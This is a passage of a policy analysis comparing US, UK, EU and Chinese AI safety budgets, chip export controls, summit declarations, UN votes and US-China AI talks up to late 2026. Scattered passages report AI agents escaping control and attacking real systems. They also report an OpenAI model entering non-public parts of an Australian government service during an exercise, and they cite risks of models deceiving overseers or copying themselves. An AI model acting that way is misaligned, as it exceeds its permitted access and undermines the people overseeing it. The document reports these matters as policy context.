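Without the drones, the request is $48.9 billion (46.0 + 2.4 + 0.5), about 1,750 times CAISI's $28 million. With the drones, it is about 3,660 times that amount.

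Britain's 2025 Spending Review provided £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That includes £240 million for the AI Security Institute, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies, and a twentyfold expansion of public computing for research. The plan's other spending is therefore £1.76 billion, or 7.3 times the £240 million for safety. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, the UK government says. Adding all of that would raise the ratio to 14 to 1, but the true figure is probably lower because some of the money pays for programmes that the funder runs for the technology department.

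In February 2025 von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, and she expected €150 billion of it to come from private investors. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for the gigafactories. In China, the state's third semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan of registered capital (about $49 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar), and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion). The chip fund is an investor in the AI fund, so the two amounts cannot simply be added. China does not publish what its armed forces spend on AI.

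| Place and basis | Safety work, per year | Other public AI money, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2027 request, military AI without drones | $28m | $48.9bn | 1,750 |
| The same, with the $46bn for computing spread over five years | $28m | $12.1bn | 430 |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Spending Review, civilian | $80m | $590m | 7.3 |
| United Kingdom, after the October 2026 Budget | $134m | $678m | 5 |
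| European Union, gigafactory fund spread over five years | about $7m (assumed cost per head) | $4.6bn | about 670 |
| China, AI fund | not published | $8.6bn in total | none |

The table gives amounts in dollars at late-2026 exchange rates, not adjusted for inflation, and spreads the British totals evenly over four years. The American rows include only military funding and the British rows only civilian funding, so the gap between 1,750 and 7 is weak evidence of how the two governments differ. The American military budget would be far larger than any British programme whatever either government thought about AI risk.

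### Why 1,750 to 1 is not a ranking

Congress has not yet approved most of the American money. It gave the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Working Group $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and officials asked for $54.6 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request is in the base budget. The rest is in the mandatory request, which Congress would have to approve separately. The working group's enacted 2026 funding is 21 times CAISI's. In 2027 it would be 36 times CAISI's if Congress grants only the base budget amount, and 1,950 times if it grants everything.

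The budget labels are also imprecise. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that $70 billion would go to drones and counter-drone work, all of it for existing systems and technologies. The drone line also includes $13.5 billion for logistics and only $4.5 billion for the software that lets autonomous systems work together. MeriTalk gives another total, $58.5 billion, by combining AI with joint command and control.

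The announced totals also combine public money with money from other sources. The European Commission said that InvestAI's first money would come from existing EU programmes, and the EU budget is meant to take on risk in the gigafactory fund so that other investors will join. The British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under control, has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

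Governments may spend less on safety work because it costs less. Suppose a government values a complete testing programme at $50 billion and a military data centre at $12 billion, and the programme costs $100 million while the data centre costs $10 billion (all invented figures). It will buy both, because each is worth more than it costs, and it will spend a hundred times as much on the data centre even though it values the testing more. An extra billion for testing might achieve nothing if there were no more qualified people to hire. Budgets therefore show how much effort a government puts into each goal, but they would show how much it values each result only if the price of each result were known.

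Private spending distorts both columns of the table, because companies pay for most frontier AI work and do most of the safety testing. Governments can require companies by law to pay for safety testing, as the EU does by making developers assess their own models. A strict regulator with a small budget may therefore get more safety work done than a better-funded one without legal powers.

Budgets are better evidence of a government's priorities when it has to cut something. The Trump administration's June order on frontier models deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, yet its 2027 budget would cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber-defence body, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). That is about forty times the increase planned for CAISI. The Pentagon requested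 $20.5 billion for its own cyber work in the same year, so the administration still cares about cyberattacks but seems to prefer that the military handle them.

### New money after an alarm

The change in Britain's AI security budget is more informative than its size. In October 2025 ministers planned to keep the AI Security Institute's budget flat, at slightly below its existing level. A year later, after the summer's incidents with escaped agents, they added £120 million, increasing its four-year plan by half. The package, described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), also includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for AI-assisted cyber defence. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, reports more than £415 million for security, £140 million for British AI companies and at least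 £120 million for wider adoption.

Ministers gave security about £1.60 of the new money for every £1 they gave to growth and sovereignty. Of the security money, 71% went to countering biological and cyber threats. Like the laws, this spending favours familiar dangers. But Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". Before this, no part of government had clear responsibility for the danger of AI systems acting on their own.

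Safety receives £400 million (the institute's £240 million plus the £120 million and the £40 million), and the rest receives about five times as much, £2,020 million (1,760 + 140 + 120). The most likely reason for the shift is that ministers raised their estimate of the risk, but this does not show that they would slow AI down. HM Treasury presented the security money as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain, and OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, twice the laboratory's public funding.

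### What Washington paid to stay ahead

Chip exports are a harder test of priorities than budgets, because each decision either costs American companies sales or gives a rival computing power. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed weaker chips that fell just below the limits. A year later officials tightened the limits to cover those chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which was weaker still at training models. Sales to China and other restricted destinations had been 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

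The Biden administration thus placed at least a high value on a lead in chips, but it never had to choose between keeping that lead and accepting an offer of mutual limits from Beijing.

In April 2025 the Trump administration extended its export licence requirements to Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia warned that it might lose $5.5 billion on chips and commitments it could no longer use. That month Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need. By July the administration had agreed to let H20 sales to China resume, and officials linked the decision to the rare-earth talks. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

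The administration is unlikely to have changed its values in three months. Refusing to sell the chips had become harder because Beijing had found something to withhold in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers became addicted to American technology. This strategy also seeks advantage, but it relies on sales to create dependence instead of a ban to deny access.

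In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of what a company shipped to American customers or reduce the supply available to them. The chips also had to enter the United States first, where they had to pass independent testing and were subject to a 25% tariff.

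Nvidia asked to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but Trump never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The article places the H200 two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips. The administration apparently insisted on keeping a two-generation lead but was open to negotiating the sale of chips at least that far behind, which is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had declared out of date in 2022.

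Tariff revenue can hardly have been the main reason for allowing the exports. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 chips. If all had shipped at an assumed price of $30,000 each, sales would have totaled $26.4 billion and the tariff $6.6 billion, less than a thousandth of a year's federal spending. Revenue for American chipmakers mattered more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban would only help Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

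### Approved, not shipped

The licences show that the administration wanted to sell chips but was selective. Officials approved about a quarter of the 3,444,160 chips that companies had asked to export. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that they rejected requests by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Beijing could not have stopped those chips at its own border, though US officials may have had other reasons for refusing them.

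Offices within the government disagreed about the sales. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD received approval for 272,000 chips in all, according to the company figures in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and the Pentagon added three of them after the approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records in November, and its chairman, Brian Mast, wants a law that would let Congress block such sales. An analyst who read only the Commerce Department's decisions would therefore overestimate how willing Washington as a whole is to trade away its lead.

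For much of 2026 the approvals led to few shipments. The committee's records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described July deliveries as negligible, although Washington had licensed more buyers, and Kessler told the committee that month that there had been very few. Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

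Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion, which would pay for only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sales, or one of the numbers is wrong.

On 16 November the administration tightened the controls by requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power on American chips to Chinese companies. The next day Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, without giving a reason. Huang had lost his job the week before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he saw no need for further limits on older chips.

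The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule on remote access could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2027, which would make it by far the most expensive step since 2022. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, refusing China costs the United States very little while chips are scarce, and the refusal is weaker evidence of how much Washington values its lead than the bank's estimate implies. The step did cause diplomatic friction. Washington took it three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. If Washington saw its chip controls mainly as leverage in negotiations,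 it would more likely have offered to loosen them before the meeting, or at least waited.

### Why Beijing turned chips away

Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips since the H20 came back on sale. In July 2025 the cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and officials then urged companies to avoid it. In 2026 they restricted imports of the H200 while pressing technology companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express reports that several large internet companies each obtained only about 10,000 H200s. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them.

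Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and the H200 is better than most of what they can buy at home. By keeping it out, Beijing accepted slower AI progress now so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers. A government whose first aim was to catch up at the frontier as soon as possible would have let the chips in, so the decision is good evidence that Beijing values technological sovereignty enough to give up some speed.

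Recent American policy also made the choice more reasonable. Within a year and a half, Washington banned the H20, allowed it, allowed a better chip, and then restricted the renting of chips abroad. In the hypothetical European example, a domestic alternative was worth its cost once the probability of losing access rose above 37.5%. A Chinese official who had seen these reversals could put the probability well above that. Lutnick's remark about addiction would have confirmed to that official that the sales were meant to make China dependent.

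Three other explanations could account for some of the same behaviour. Officials may fear that the chips contain hidden controls, and the requirement to test them in the United States would not ease that fear. They may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. Or the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, because Chinese companies could rent better American chips in other countries. ByteDance and Alibaba's applications for South-East Asia show how much they wanted computing power outside China.

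The November rule makes that last route harder, so Beijing's next decisions will show more about its priorities than its earlier ones did. If it now lets the chips waiting in Hong Kong cross the border, its earlier refusals depended partly on having access elsewhere. If it keeps them out and its developers have to make do with domestic processors, self-reliance matters more to it than speed. Even then, it would be unclear how Beijing ranks mutual restraint, because a government can build its own chips either to race later or to sign an agreement without fear of being cut off.

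## Summit declarations and United Nations votes

A government decides alone whether to sell chips to a rival or refuse a rival's chips, but at a summit or in the United Nations (UN) it must respond publicly to a text that other governments helped write. The United States, China and the Europeans have responded to at least 13 such texts on AI since 2023. None is binding, so signing one has few consequences and is weak evidence of a government's priorities. Refusing is slightly stronger evidence, because it embarrasses the host and leads reporters to ask why.

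In the table, "consensus" means that the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states can vote, adopted a resolution without a vote. For the military texts, the EU column refers to EU member states, which sign individually.

| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI (February 2023) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Most members signed |
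| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| US political declaration on military AI (2023) | Author | Did not sign | Signed | Most members signed |
| US-led General Assembly resolution (March 2024) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Seoul leaders' and ministers' texts (May 2024) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| China-led General Assembly resolution (July 2024) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
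| Seoul blueprint on military AI (September 2024) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Most members signed |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | Refused | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Resolution creating a UN scientific panel and dialogue (August 2025) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Declined to back | Backed | Backed | Backed |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI (February 2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Some members signed |
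| Vote appointing the UN panel's members (February 2026) | Against | For | For | Members for |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

### From catastrophe to access

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named both misuse and "unintended issues of control" as risks. China signed the declaration ten months before its own standards committee first described an AI that competes with humans for control. The signatories promised only to share evidence about the risks and write national policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances".

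The texts from the May 2024 Seoul summit, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. They hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France, but that summit produced no agreed thresholds.

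China signed neither Seoul text and does not appear to have explained why. Some of the wording may have deterred it. The leaders' text, which ten countries and the EU signed, calls for protecting democratic values and builds on a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies. The ministers' text relied on a network of AI safety institutes, and China did not yet have such an institute. Dislike of the subject is a less likely reason, since China's own framework, released that September, covered self-copying AI, and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul.

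The next two summits moved the focus away from risk. In their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French organisers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" and planned to show 50 projects in the public interest. The first priority in the Paris statement was wider access to AI. The words "safety" and "risk" no longer appeared in the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of its endorsers. That declaration covers access, adoption, skills, science and energy. Its closest reference to danger is a statement that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

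Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, credited Vice President JD Vance with the change, saying in New Delhi that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The dates do not support giving Vance much of the credit for the Paris text. He spoke on 11 February 2025, and EU member states had finished approving the statement on 6 February (Council of the European Union, 2025, *End of Written Procedure*). The French had moved away from catastrophic risk before he arrived, and the United States then refused to sign the statement.

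The larger number of participating countries probably had more effect. Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley, and 90 have endorsed the New Delhi text. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate, so they gain more from cheap access to AI than from safety tests on other countries' models. India spoke for them, and Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News, in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that it was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of a race between the United States and China. China also promoted access in its wider governance proposals. The text reflects American preferences mainly in its qualifications, such as "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty, though American negotiators may not have written them.

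### Two refusals in Paris

Vance opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries' partner of choice.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
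- AI should create jobs for American workers.

He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States, with American chips. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in The Journal. He warned that partnering with suppliers of cheap Chinese technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported.

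In the speech, Vance clearly stated a preference for relative advantage, which would be odd from a government that put mutual restraint first. But he was also bargaining. He complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and named the EU's rules on online content and data protection. Bargaining gave him a reason to overstate the disagreement that Yoder describes, and some of his scorn for safety may have been aimed at European regulators of social media.

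Vance did not explain in his speech why the United States refused to sign. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that American officials declined to give their reasons. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that they objected to wording such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". The New Delhi text, which the United States signed a year later, fits those reports because it contains neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive".

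The British government's reason for not signing was nearly the opposite of Vance's argument. Officials said they agreed with much of the statement but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to say what in the statement the government disagreed with (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

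He had a point, because Britain later endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains even less about national security and nothing on global governance. If the stated objections had decided the first refusal, ministers should have refused again. They may instead have wanted to avoid standing apart from a new American administration two weeks before Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Trump. Starmer's office told reporters "This isn't about the US", according to BusinessCloud. Britain's later choices give that denial some support. In February 2026 it supported the scientific report, the UN panel and the declaration on military AI, all of which the United States turned down.

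### Armies sign less

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a general call for responsible use. The United States also launched its own political declaration, which nearly 60 countries, but not China, had joined by late 2024. In September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it.

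Two months later, Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control those decisions. China had accepted in a bilateral meeting a principle it declined at a multilateral one hosted by an American ally. This is the best example in the record of a refusal that reflects the forum or the other contents of a text rather than the principle itself, and it is a reason for caution in interpreting the other refusals.

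At the series' February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries. He may be right, but governments with Stag Hunt or Deadlock preferences might also have declined to sign, so the two missing signatures don't prove it.

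American policy on military AI also changed between presidents. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against another in 2025. The two resolutions were similar enough in subject to make this a fairer comparison than most. The change fits the Department of War's instruction to treat slowness as the greater danger.

### Consensus in New York, then a vote

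In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which encouraged safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The United States proposed it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, that urged richer countries to help poorer ones build their capacity to use AI. The Chinese resolution also included a call for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China could cite against export controls. The United States accepted that wording but still tightened its chip controls again before the end of the year.

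Neither resolution covers military AI. Both governments could therefore support them without giving anything up in the area where each most fears the other.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created by consensus an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members. 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and America's main allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States had not asked for a vote when the panel was created, but given its later opposition, it almost certainly did not support the panel then either.

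The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out days before that vote. The report and the panel have separate origins, but the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and now co-chairs the panel. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a critical blog post, cites a TIME article saying that the United States had refused to back the safety report, while 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the EU, had backed it. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. As chair he was in a position to know, so the account of the refusal is probably accurate.

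The evidence does not establish the blog's explanation that Washington wants no constraint on its companies. TIME said it was unclear whether the administration objected to the report's content or was leaving international bodies, as it had left the World Health Organization. The report also contains no rules that could constrain a company. The United States backed the first edition in 2025, but that edition appeared nine days after Trump took office, so the support came from Biden's officials.

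On 20 February Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI" because adoption could not thrive under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (Daily Tribune, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States endorsed the summit declaration the next day. This was consistent with his position, since the declaration creates no regulator and contains no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Within three weeks, the United States had declined a scientific assessment of risk, limits on military AI and a UN body, and had signed the only text that included none of them.

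### The Security Council in September 2026

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, a Reuters report in Arab News. He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead.

The next day the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The governments then answered, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports:

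- Kratsios opposed a global regulator. He wanted countries to build their own expertise and share best practices.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.
- The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI.
- Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

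Judging by these statements alone, China and Europe seem to want restraint and the United States does not. But much of the difference may come from the American lead in AI, since a UN regulator with real powers would put most of the burden on American companies. The American refusal is more informative than Chinese and European support, because it left the United States nearly alone in the Assembly and lost it some good will among allies.

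The US record is much better evidence of Washington's view of global institutions than of its view of AI risk. While Trump was rejecting a "globalist scheme", his officials were discussing with Beijing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. A government that wanted no cooperation at all would have refused the talks as well. Washington's behaviour fits a government that disliked 193-member bodies but feared a serious accident, but it also fits one that wanted to warn its rival of accidents while racing ahead.

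### Do the powers agree only on the deadliest risks?

Some observers see broad agreement despite these quarrels. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a July commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, lists four risks that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It promotes a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, which proposes an international compact on those risks.

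The United States and China both signed, or both joined a consensus on, six of the 13 texts in the table. Of those six, only the 2023 Bletchley Declaration is mainly about catastrophic danger. The others deal in general terms with development, access, scientific advice or responsible military use. The texts both governments have agreed to since Bletchley contain almost nothing about deadly risks. This is partly because vague texts attract more signatures, so it doesn't show that either government has stopped worrying about those risks.

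The commentary instead relies on national laws, drafts and frameworks, many of which are weaker evidence than a government's signature. The Chinese evidence is largely voluntary standards and a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab, the Emirati evidence is a policy of the company G42, and the main American bill it cites was a discussion draft. The commentary also argues that a consensus is forming around a computing-power threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations. But the EU's threshold is at least ten times lower, and Trump's June order does not use computing power.

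Of the four risks, misuse by terrorists attracts the most agreement. No government gains from an engineered epidemic, and in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Manipulation attracts the least agreement. Vance saw the threat as governments that police "so-called misinformation", while the Chinese frameworks treat illegal opinions and "cognitive warfare" as the danger. The two governments could therefore sign the same statement against manipulation while each had the other in mind.

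Loss of control falls between these. The commentary itself calls it the most debated of the four, which is hard to reconcile with "nobody disputes". Official attention to it has grown on both sides since July, after the agents' attacks on real systems, so the claim is somewhat better supported than when it was published.

Even complete agreement on the list would not show how each government ranks the outcomes, because two governments that dread the same disaster can both still prefer a unilateral lead. The commentary partly allows for this. It predicts that the powers will keep fighting over chips and capability, and it proposes only testing, thresholds and incident reports. Those measures would help a government in any of the four games. An offer by a government to limit its own training runs would be better evidence of how it ranks the outcomes, but neither Washington nor Beijing has made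 one in a multilateral text.

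## US-China talks and the question of mutual restraint

Nothing published shows that either government has offered such a limit in their direct talks. Since 2024 Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. Neither promise requires a government to give up a lead, so they don't establish that either government ranks mutual restraint above a unilateral lead. The talks still show what each government was willing to put in writing and what reasons officials gave for going no further.

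### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had arranged six months earlier. They issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its diplomats protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

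In Lima that November, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement is firmer because both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. It was also easy to make, since American nuclear policy already kept a human in the loop and nothing public suggested that Beijing meant to hand the decision to a machine. A government with any of the four orderings could have agreed, because an accidental nuclear war would not help anyone win an AI race.

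Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced little on AI that either side put in writing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but has no entry on AI. Yet Bessent announced that same month that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The protocol may have been too vague to list, or the White House may have thought farm sales mattered more to its readers.

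By July the two governments were planning a fuller discussion for Xi's return visit. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to top the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, and predicted tighter American controls whatever the talks produced. Many Americans likewise suspect that China talks about safety because it fears falling behind. A government that sees the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness has little reason to make concessions in return.

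### One agreement, two texts

Trade officials prepared the September agreement. On the weekend before Xi's state visit, the US and Chinese economic teams discussed AI during their talks on tariffs and trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House, and each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

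| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |

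The two texts match so closely in substance that officials probably negotiated the wording. The difference in terms is smaller than it looks, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for systems far beyond human ability. The difference could still matter in a dispute. If a fairly ordinary Chinese AI agent damaged an American network, Beijing's text would plainly cover it, but an American official would have to explain why the agent counted as super intelligence.

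Neither list contains a limit on models, a testing requirement or any way to check what the other side does. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. Before the talks, Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

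Xi's remarks on AI went a little further than the list. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which is a request as well as a principle because China is cut off from the best American chips. In the Chinese account summarised in Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*, Trump agreed that the dialogue on AI should continue.

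### What would count as an incident

Neither government has told the public what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which events would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

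Specialists interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said anything affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

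In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Triolo's threshold would have called for a warning to Beijing, but Chan's would not.

The two governments also cannot share information about AI incidents they do not know about. Triolo said both would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. US federal law imposes no such general duty, and California's law covers few near misses, so the US government could learn that an AI agent had escaped from news reports, at about the same time as the Chinese government.

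The best argument for the channel is that it could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warned that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared idea of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government with Deadlock preferences would want to avoid that mistake as much as one with Stag Hunt preferences. Setting up the channel therefore shows that both governments fear an accidental clash, but not whether either would slow down to prevent accidents.

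### Shenzhen

Bessent described what Washington wanted from the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Testing before release is the most ambitious subject either government has proposed for the dialogue, because exchanging methods could later help each side judge the other's safety claims. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not include pre-release testing.

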